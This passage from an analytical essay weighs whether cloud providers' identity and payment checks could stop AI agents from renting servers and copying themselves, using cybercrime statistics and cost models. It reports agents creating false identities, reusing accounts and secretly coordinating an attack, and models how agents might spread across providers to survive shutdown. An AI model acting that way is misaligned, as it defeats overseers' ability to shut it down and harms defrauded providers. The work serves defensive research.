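The middle row gives the correct pass rate even though 80% of the cases are missing. The bottom row includes far more cases but gives half the correct rate. A company that gets better at logging refused attempts but not at noticing successful fraud could therefore make its estimate worse.

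### The dark figure

Criminologists call crime that never enters the records the dark figure. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes a dispute between "realists", who wanted statistics to capture as much of the real crime as possible, and "institutionalists", who argued that crime has meaning only through society's organised response to it. Biderman and Reiss concluded that when a new method reveals hidden crime, which kinds it selects matters more than how much it reveals. They applied this to surveys too, because researchers also sort people's answers into categories.

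Recent British figures show why selection matters. ONS (2026), in *Crime in England and Wales*, gives both the estimate from its Crime Survey, in which interviewers ask people about the past year, and the numbers that reached Report Fraud, the national reporting system:

| Source, year to June 2026 | Frauds | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Crime Survey estimate | 4.5 million | +11% |
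| Reported directly to Report Fraud | 348,944 | +15% |
| Referred by Cifas | 405,990 | +8% |
| Referred by UK Finance | about 1 million | +79% |

There is about one direct report of fraud for every 13 frauds in the survey. The ratio for computer misuse is almost the same, with 62,241 recorded offences for an estimated 817,000 incidents.

The three kinds of report total about 1.75 million, or 39% of the survey estimate. That share means little because many of the reports are from companies about frauds against themselves, which the survey excludes, and the same fraud may be counted more than once. UK Finance's reports are also treated as information for investigators, not as recorded crimes.

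The three kinds of report together grew by about 42% in a year, almost four times as fast as the survey estimate. Most of the increase came from UK Finance, and ONS attributes the rise there mainly to greater engagement with UK Finance's members. Someone who relied on the reports might think that banks' controls had become much weaker, though the increase came mostly from banks sharing more information.

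The frauds that victims don't report are probably not typical. Of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, around 3 million involved a loss, and victims were fully refunded in 2.1 million of those. That left victims out of pocket in about 0.9 million cases, or 21% of all the frauds. Victims in the other cases had less reason to contact the police, so police records probably overrepresent large, unrefunded losses and underrepresent small card frauds. The survey must also include some failed attempts, since 1.2 million of the frauds caused no loss, but it can only include attempts the victim knew about.

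The survey mainly corrects for crimes that victims don't report. It misses fraud that nobody noticed, and fraud using a synthetic identity leaves no victim to interview. It covers people aged 16 and over in ordinary households, so it leaves out businesses, student halls and care homes. If a criminal opened a cloud account with a stolen card, the cardholder might tell an interviewer about the card, but the survey would miss the cloud company's unpaid bill.

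### How a few answers can drive a total

Surveys can also report more crime than there was. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined surveys of losses from cybercrime and concluded that nobody should trust their totals. The problem starts with how a survey turns a sample into a national figure:

**estimated total = sum of the answers × population ÷ number of people who answered**

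If a survey of 1,000 people estimates losses for a population of 200 million, each dollar that a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the estimate. One respondent who claims $50,000 adds $10 billion.

Errors in survey answers about losses don't cancel out, because someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. Surveys about sex have a similar problem. Men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, though the averages must be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers.

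In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) discarded the answers of two of its nearly 5,000 respondents. Those answers would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of $15.6 billion in losses. The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so losses seemed to fall sharply and then recover. With the two answers included, the 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, in line with the others, so the apparent drop may have come from discarding them. If so, the other estimates may also include answers that should have been removed, though the surveys could have differed in other ways.

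Surveys of rare crimes have two further problems. First, victims may be more likely to answer than other people. If 1% of the population are victims, and half of them answer but only a tenth of everyone else does, almost 5% of respondents will be victims. Florêncio and Herley think this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner, which found a victim rate ten times as high as estimates from other methods. Second, some respondents invent crimes. If 1% of respondents are victims and another 1% invent a crime, half of the reported cases are false.

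A mean loss far above the median is a simple warning sign. In Gartner's survey the median loss was $200 and the mean was $857, which implies that a few large claims produced most of the total. Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any estimate published without both numbers or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are.

ONS's estimate of 4.5 million frauds is much less vulnerable to a single extreme answer, because it counts incidents instead of adding up money. Invented incidents could still inflate it. The survey represents about 49 million people, so if 1% of respondents each invented one fraud, that would account for about 490,000 incidents, or 11% of the fraud estimate. The same number of invented incidents would be 60% of the estimate for computer misuse, which is rarer. If the rate of invention stayed steady, it would affect the level of the estimates more than the trend.

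ONS's provisional figure is that only 48% of the people it approached for the survey in the year to March 2026 took part. Its own review found that the low response had little effect on reliability. But the survey seems much better at showing whether fraud is rising than exactly how much there is.

### Which cost estimates hold up

In 2011 the British government published an estimate by Detica, a security company, that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year. It put businesses' losses at £21 billion of that, largely from spying and stolen trade secrets. Few experts believed the estimate, and the Ministry of Defence then asked Anderson and colleagues to work out what was known about the cost of cybercrime.

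They separated the types of crime and distinguished criminals' income from victims' losses and the cost of defence. Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Their estimates of the yearly cost to a typical citizen, in pounds, euros or dollars, are deliberately rough:

| Type of crime | 2012 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
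| Tax and welfare fraud | low hundreds | low hundreds |
| Payment fraud and similar crimes | a few | tens |
| New computer crimes | tens of pence or cents | tens of cents |

The 2019 study describes the overall picture as unchanged, although the middle row moved up. This could be because payment fraud had more than doubled in value. But *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk by one of the researchers, puts the 2012 figure in the tens as well. The estimates are probably accurate to within a factor of ten, which is enough to rank the types of crime but not to tell whether a control cut fraud by a fifth.

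Some findings are firmer. By 2019 several victim surveys agreed that about half of all property crime was online. Payment fraud had grown, but the total value of payments had grown faster, so fraud had fallen slightly as a share of payments. But Clayton warns against carelessly scaling survey results up to whole populations, because the surveys asked different questions.

Clayton found no compelling evidence for estimates of losses from industrial espionage, though governments kept promoting them. Even a company may lower its estimate of its own losses. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first put the damage from one incident at $255 million and later cut it to $84 million.

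Many headline figures also include what people spend on protection. Professional Security's *Fraud against businesses costs £5.2 billion a year* reports a Home Office estimate for England and Wales in the year to March 2024. Of the £5.2 billion, £4.2 billion was spent in anticipation of fraud, on things such as staff training and detection software. Only £0.8 billion resulted from fraud itself, including lost output as well as the money criminals took. Treating the headline figure as criminals' income therefore overstates that income by a factor of more than six and makes the controls look much weaker than they are.

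### When only the successes are visible

Case studies have a more basic problem than loss estimates do, because they may include no failed attempts. Suppose 1,000 groups use false identities to try to get free computing from cloud companies. Of these, 900 fail unnoticed and 100 succeed. Police, journalists and security companies document 20 of the successful groups.

| Groups included | Number | Succeeded | Apparent success rate |
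|---|---|---|---|
| Documented groups | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| All successful groups | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All groups that tried | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A researcher could find the 80 undocumented successes, write up every group that ever succeeded, and still not know that nine out of ten groups failed. This is called survivorship bias.

Recorded profits are also misleading because large thefts attract more attention. Suppose 1,000 groups each spent $25,000 on an attempt. The 20 documented groups took $1 million each, another 80 took $10,000 each, and the remaining 900 took nothing. The case studies would show a 40-fold return, but the average group would have taken $20,800 and lost $4,200 after expenses.

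The best-known cases, such as Ho Jun Jia's $5.2 million of unpaid computing and PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts, are good evidence of what a criminal can achieve, but they probably give an exaggerated impression of what a typical one does.

A provider's list of closed accounts has the opposite bias. It includes only accounts the provider caught, which can make account lifetimes look far too short. Suppose a criminal opens 100 accounts on the same day. The provider closes 60 of them after an average of 10 days, and the other 40 are still running a year later. Based on the closed accounts alone, the average lifetime is 10 days, but the average for all 100 is already 152 days and still rising. By Little's law, someone opening 10 accounts a day would seem to hold 100 at a time but would really have about 1,520 after a year. A provider can avoid this mistake if it selects accounts by opening date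 and reports how many are still active.

### Estimating the missing cases

Providers are the best source on failed attempts, since they are often the only ones who see them. They would need to log every attempt, including those they refuse, apply a fixed rule for deciding which were fraudulent, and let outsiders check the results. Clayton, who has obtained many datasets from companies under confidentiality agreements, says researchers in the field have begun to realise that nobody can reproduce their papers, because they can't share the data. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which he directed, addresses part of this problem by collecting datasets and sharing them with academics who sign an agreement. More than 25 research groups had joined by 2019. A similar arrangement could work for records of refused sign-ups.

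Leaked criminal records contain things that no seller would advertise, such as the unsold stock and refunds in the leaked card shop's database. Researchers need a way to confirm that a leak is genuine, and several leaks from different groups would be much more useful than one. Even then, leaks mostly come from businesses that lasted long enough to build up records, so researchers can use them to learn how many stolen cards failed at a successful shop, but not how many shops went out of business.

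Test purchases let researchers count failures themselves. When Thomas and colleagues bought fake Twitter accounts, they found that Twitter had already suspended 90% of one batch, which they couldn't have learned from the sellers' prices. Researchers need permission from the company whose accounts are on sale, and they need to include less reputable sellers. They also need to buy repeatedly, because sellers and controls change. The method misses anyone who never managed to produce an account to sell. Testers can avoid that problem by submitting their own forged documents, but the forgeries have to resemble the ones criminals use.

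Capture-recapture is a statistical method that biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake must contain many more. The formula is:

**estimated total = number on first list × number on second list ÷ number on both**

Suppose security companies have documented 20 of the 100 successful groups, police have files on 25, and five groups appear in both. The estimated total is 20 × 25 ÷ 5, or 100. The two lists include only 40 different groups, but the small overlap suggests that another 60 exist.

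The method needs two independent lists that cover the same period and identify groups consistently. If security companies pass their cases to the police, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 10 groups on both lists, the estimate would be 50. If police concentrate on domestic groups and security companies on foreign ones, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. A third list can help reveal such problems.

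Capture-recapture applied to lists of successful groups would still miss the 900 that failed. Estimating how many failed would require lists of failures, such as two cloud companies' records of fraudulent sign-ups they refused. The companies would have to recognise the same group in both sets of records, perhaps by a shared device or card. They would also have to allow for groups that tried one company only because the other had turned them away, since these would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

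## From criminals' results to AI agents

Even if cloud companies published every sign-up they refused, the records would be about people, not AI agents. Unsponsored agents differ from human criminals in ways that change what an account costs them, how often they pass the checks and how long their accounts last. Some of these differences help the agent and others hurt it, so criminals' results need adjusting in both directions before they can be applied to agents.

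### Where agents and criminals differ

| Difference | What it changes | Agent's position compared with a criminal's |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap labour that can work in parallel | Cost per attempt | Better |
| Copies can share what they learn | Pass rate over time | Probably better |
| No face, body or legal name | Pass rate | Worse where a provider checks documents or faces |
| Little starting money | Number of attempts | Worse |
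| Copies behave alike | Account lifetime | Worse |
| Needs a model and processors to run it | Running costs | Worse |
| A human helps | Most of the above | About the same |

Agents also can't go to prison, which mainly affects how many of them try.

Cheap labour helps most against checks that take only time. Suppose a sign-up takes ten minutes and 5% of attempts succeed. Each successful account then requires $50 of labour from a person whose time is worth $15 an hour, or $3.33 from an agent that costs $1 an hour to run. But if every attempt also uses up a $14.55 stolen card, the person spends $341 per account and the agent $294, a saving of only 14%. An email code or a CAPTCHA should therefore lose much of its value against agents, while a payment card should keep most of it.

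Shared learning could matter more. Suppose it takes 20 failed attempts, at $2 each, to work out how to pass a check. If 100 criminals each learn this alone, they fail 2,000 times and spend $4,000, while 100 copies of an agent that share their results fail 20 times in total and spend $40. Criminals share knowledge too, but more slowly. About three months after Google blocked one source of phone numbers, sellers of phone-verified accounts had started to find replacements.

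Agents may not learn this well, for two reasons. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that updates its own memory or strategy can get worse at things it used to do correctly, and that small errors build up over long tasks. Also, if all the copies use the same approach, a single fix can stop them all.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, states that identity and money-laundering rules assume a human holds the account, so when an agent controls one, it is unclear whether the customer is the agent's operator or the company that provides the model. An agent's lack of a face is a disadvantage only where someone checks for one. At NIST's limits for remote identity checks, having to fake the face as well as the document makes an accepted application about 14 times as expensive. A person has no such advantage over an agent at a cloud company that asks only for a card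 and a phone code.

A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without giving a name, but administrators can still shut down the servers the agent runs on. For that reason, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), another survey, disputes the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous.

An agent with little money often can't survive a run of failed attempts that a criminal usually could. Suppose each attempt to get an account costs $15 and succeeds 10% of the time. Someone with $1,000 can make 66 attempts and is almost certain to get an account. An agent with $100 can make six, which gives it a 47% chance of success. A criminal who runs out of money can also earn more elsewhere, but an agent that can't pay for its server stops running.

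Copies of one agent may be easy to link because they behave alike, and the way they handle money could make them easier still to link. Qu and colleagues describe agents that each keep their own wallet, agents that share one wallet with their developer, and agents that keep their own wallet but pay the developer a share. They expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason to build them. On most blockchains, payments to and from a common wallet would link the copies to one another.

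Unlike a human criminal, an AI agent has to run a model on graphics processors that it controls or buy access from a company that runs one. New cloud accounts often have no quota for graphics processors, which makes running a model difficult. Buying access is easier, but the model company can cut the agent off, and some of these companies now check identities. An agent that runs its own model is also limited to models that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best commercial models in late 2025, so this limit delays such agents more than it stops them.

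A human helper removes most of an agent's disadvantages. The helper can show a face, open a bank account and supply some money, so human criminals' pass rates apply almost directly to the agent. If Qu and colleagues are right that the first self-funding agents will pay their developers, many early agents will have someone with a reason to help them, but the police can find that person. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes asking, for every agent, who can pause it, revoke its permissions or put right what it has done. A developer who collects an agent's income but can't answer those questions would be a good target for investigators.

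### What tests of AI agents have found

AISI's benchmark, *RepliBench*, tests some of the abilities an unsponsored agent would need. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model to a new machine and keeping it there. The first five models tested succeeded at many of these steps but did not pose a credible threat of copying themselves.

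AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The tasks included simplified versions of passing a know-your-customer check and buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at getting computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves to a machine and keep access to it.

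AISI's tasks were simplified and didn't use real companies' fraud checks, so this 60% shouldn't be used as the pass rate in the cost formula. At $2 an attempt, it would give $3.33 per account. The best document checker in the US government's tests accepted under 1% of fakes, which works out to $227 per account.

The average also overstates how often an agent would complete the whole process. If an agent had to get money, rent a server, copy itself and keep the copy running, and succeeded at each step 60% of the time, it would complete all four 13% of the time. Retrying would raise that figure, and the agent's lower success rates on the later steps would reduce it.

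AISI's tests ended in 2025, and there seem to be no newer public results on the same tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 60% figure is probably out of date. But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

More recent experiments test agents that take over computers instead of renting them. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, reports in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 copied an open model onto deliberately vulnerable test machines in 81% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 33%. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from spreading by themselves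 across cheap internet-connected devices. Their evidence comes from simplified tests at Anthropic, where they work.

An agent that spread this way would never face a sign-up form or card check, so stricter controls at cloud companies could push agents towards stolen computing. It is unclear how likely this is. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Zhou and Freeman's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the chance was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

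Agents have also misbehaved outside the tasks that testers set them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test in July 2026. An agent created false identities, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In a separate 2026 incident, a swarm of agents that communicated in secret attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

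These incidents are poor evidence on identity and payment controls, because humans were running the agents and paying for their computers. In AISI's case, the testers had also switched off some safety filters and allowed internet access, and they can't tell how far the agent treated the task as fictional. The agent's false identities didn't achieve their purpose, because a human reviewer rejected its work. Still, the incident weakens the assumption that agents would use false identities only if told to. It also shows that agents that reuse one another's accounts leave a trail that a provider could look for.

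*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test, which have both happened, from a full escape, which remains hypothetical. An unsponsored agent would be one that had fully escaped, or one that a person had released and then abandoned.

How many agents would try is a separate question from how many would succeed. When AISI published its trends report, it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on self-sovereign agents, argues that any capable agent with a long-term goal may find it rational to protect its computing, money and accounts, because losing them would hinder the goal. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists similar causes in a report on "sovereign agents". Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti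 koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian news report, summarises three: somebody tells an agent to survive, an agent has a task it can never finish, or an agent concludes that survival is the best way to do its job. Somebody may already have tried telling an agent to survive. CNAS gives the example of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose makers claimed to have built an AI that could pay for its own existence and multiply. CNAS considered the agents of that time limited but thinks they have improved considerably since.

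### What 100 servers would cost

The formulas for cost per usable account and for accounts held at one time combine into an estimate of what an agent would spend to stay running:

**daily cost = accounts needed × cost per usable account ÷ lifetime in days**

Suppose a family of copies needs 100 servers, each on its own account, and an account costs $50 and lasts 5 days. The copies have to open 20 accounts a day, which costs $1,000. If closing linked accounts together cuts the average lifetime to one day, they have to open 100 accounts a day, which costs $5,000.

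Those inputs are invented, and nobody seems to have published the price or typical lifetime of a fraudulent cloud account. The closest real figures are for similar goods:

- **Cost.** A stolen card at the 2018 price and a US phone code cost about $15 together. If only 31% of cards worked, the share of attempted card fraud that got past UK banks by value, the cost would be about $47. A cloud company that added the best document check from the US tests would raise it to about $274, if an attempt at the document check cost $2 and a refused card didn't end the application.
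- **Lifetime.** The PurpleUrchin miners created and used their GitHub project folders within one or two days. Google disabled 68% of one batch of phone-verified accounts within a month, which implies an average of about 26 days if it closed them at a steady rate. Charles Parks's cloud accounts lasted about seven weeks each.

With these figures, 100 servers would cost the following amounts per day:

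| Cost per usable account | Lasts 1 day | Lasts 5 days | Lasts 26 days | Lasts 49 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $1,500 | $300 | $58 | $31 |
| $47 | $4,700 | $940 | $181 | $96 |
| $274 | $27,400 | $5,480 | $1,054 | $559 |

The invented $50 is close to the cost of an account when most stolen cards fail. Account lifetime matters more than cost because it varies by a factor of 49, while cost varies by a factor of three without a document check and 18 with one. The longest lifetime probably overestimates how long an agent's account would last, since it comes from a man whose case became known because he took so much.

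Whether the agents could afford this depends on what they earn. The blog-writing agent had $32 a week left after paying for its model, or $4.57 a day, so 100 agents like it would have $457 a day to spend on accounts. That covers a $15 account that lasts 5 days but not a $47 one. The shortest lifetime at which an agent breaks even is the cost of an account divided by the money it has left each day:

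| Cost per usable account | Agent pays for its model | Agent runs its model on the unpaid account |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 3.3 days | 0.5 days |
| $47 | 10 days | 1.6 days |
| $274 | 60 days | 10 days |

These are also the shortest lifetimes at which a family of copies doesn't shrink, because each copy has to pay for at least one successor before it loses its account.

The last column is much lower because an agent that doesn't pay for its model keeps the whole $200 a week. Limits on graphics processors matter because an agent that can't run a model on a new account has to buy access to one, and then needs each account to last about six times as long. A quota of zero therefore has the same effect on an agent as a sixfold increase in the price of accounts. An agent could avoid this limit with a small model that ran well on ordinary processors.

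The agent's income is the least certain input. If it earned $180 a week instead of $200, a $47 account would have to last 27 days instead of 10. If it earned $220, 6 days would be enough. At $168, it couldn't pay for an account however long the account lasted. The $200 is one builder's own figure, and newer models may earn more and cost less.

The estimate also assumes that the agent gets its servers by fraud. Qu and colleagues note that some companies already sell model access and computing for cryptocurrency, so an agent with lawful income could pay for them without stolen cards. Whether it could get servers would then depend on whether it earned enough to cover the ordinary price and whether the provider required customers to identify themselves.

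### Do the controls form a real barrier?

Opinions differ on which step would stop agents from copying themselves. Some think it is hard to stop an agent from getting money, legally or otherwise, but fairly easy to stop it from spending the money on computing. Every rented server has an owner who can switch it off, and an agent becomes easier to notice as it makes more copies. One precedent is the spam trade, where brand owners hurt sellers by going after the few banks that would serve them. *SoK* describes a legal reading that would help, under which the company that runs the infrastructure, rather than each agent, must carry out identity checks for all the agents on its platform. CNAS wants new laws that strengthen identity checks and payment systems against sovereign agents, and limits on the release of models that anyone can download.

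The best reply is that spam sellers depended on a few dozen banks, while many companies around the world rent out computers, and people can buy the processors outright. An agent could look for the company with the laxest controls, as criminals do with cryptocurrency exchanges. In AISI's tests, models were also better at getting computing power than at keeping it, the opposite of what we would expect if buying it were the main obstacle.

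That reply works against the claim that controls could keep every agent off every server, but less well against the claim that they could keep agents operating at a small scale. A few agents on cheap machines with lax owners would be hard to find, but an agent that wanted thousands of the best graphics processors would have to deal with large companies that watch their customers closely.

Others conclude from criminals' success that the controls are not a barrier. METR's 2024 threat model found no decisive obstacle to agents multiplying, and human fraud seems to support that finding. PurpleUrchin opened 130,000 accounts without much sophistication, and Parks was back within a day of being suspended. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of AI catastrophe, argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. If so, the record of human fraud is the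 right place to look, although the article concludes that workable remedies are close at hand.

One reply is that the known cases are those where criminals succeeded, and that these criminals had advantages an agent lacks. Ho Jun Jia persuaded AWS to keep his account open after his payments failed, and Parks used companies he ran. PurpleUrchin's accounts probably earned about two cents each, which would run an agent for less than two minutes at a dollar an hour.

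Criminals can start again after losing their accounts, while an agent that loses every server is gone unless someone restarts it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that a provider closes all of a group's accounts at once. Over a year, a criminal would expect this to happen two or three times and would lose two or three weeks of work. An agent facing the same controls, with the same pass rates, would have only a 7% chance of lasting the year.

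This advantage for defenders shrinks if the agent spreads its copies across providers. If half of them used a second provider with an independent 5% chance of closing them all, and the survivors could rebuild within a week, the agent's chance of lasting the year would rise to 88%. So the reply is strong only if providers share information about linked accounts, which would lead them to close those accounts together.

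The remaining position is that the comparison is too loose to decide anything. The records include no unsponsored agents, and nobody has measured the sizes of the effects in the table of differences, which go in both directions. The estimate for 100 servers ranges from $31 to $27,400 a day, a factor of nearly 900. Someone who already believed that the controls work, or that they don't, could choose inputs that support that belief.

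That objection is fair for any single number, but a loose comparison can still rank the controls. Over almost any of the ranges above, shortening the lifetime of accounts helps more than raising their price, and limits on graphics processors matter more for agents than for most criminals. If we ignored the record on human criminals, we would also have to forecast from the details of AI agents alone.

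Direct tests could replace much of the comparison with criminals. A cloud company could let AISI or a similar body run authorised agents against its real sign-up process, with test cards and test documents, and record how many got accounts and how long they kept them. If 1,000 attempts produced 10 accounts, the true pass rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%, a far narrower range than any available now. The company's fraud staff shouldn't know which applicants are part of the test, or they would close those accounts sooner than an unauthorised agent's.
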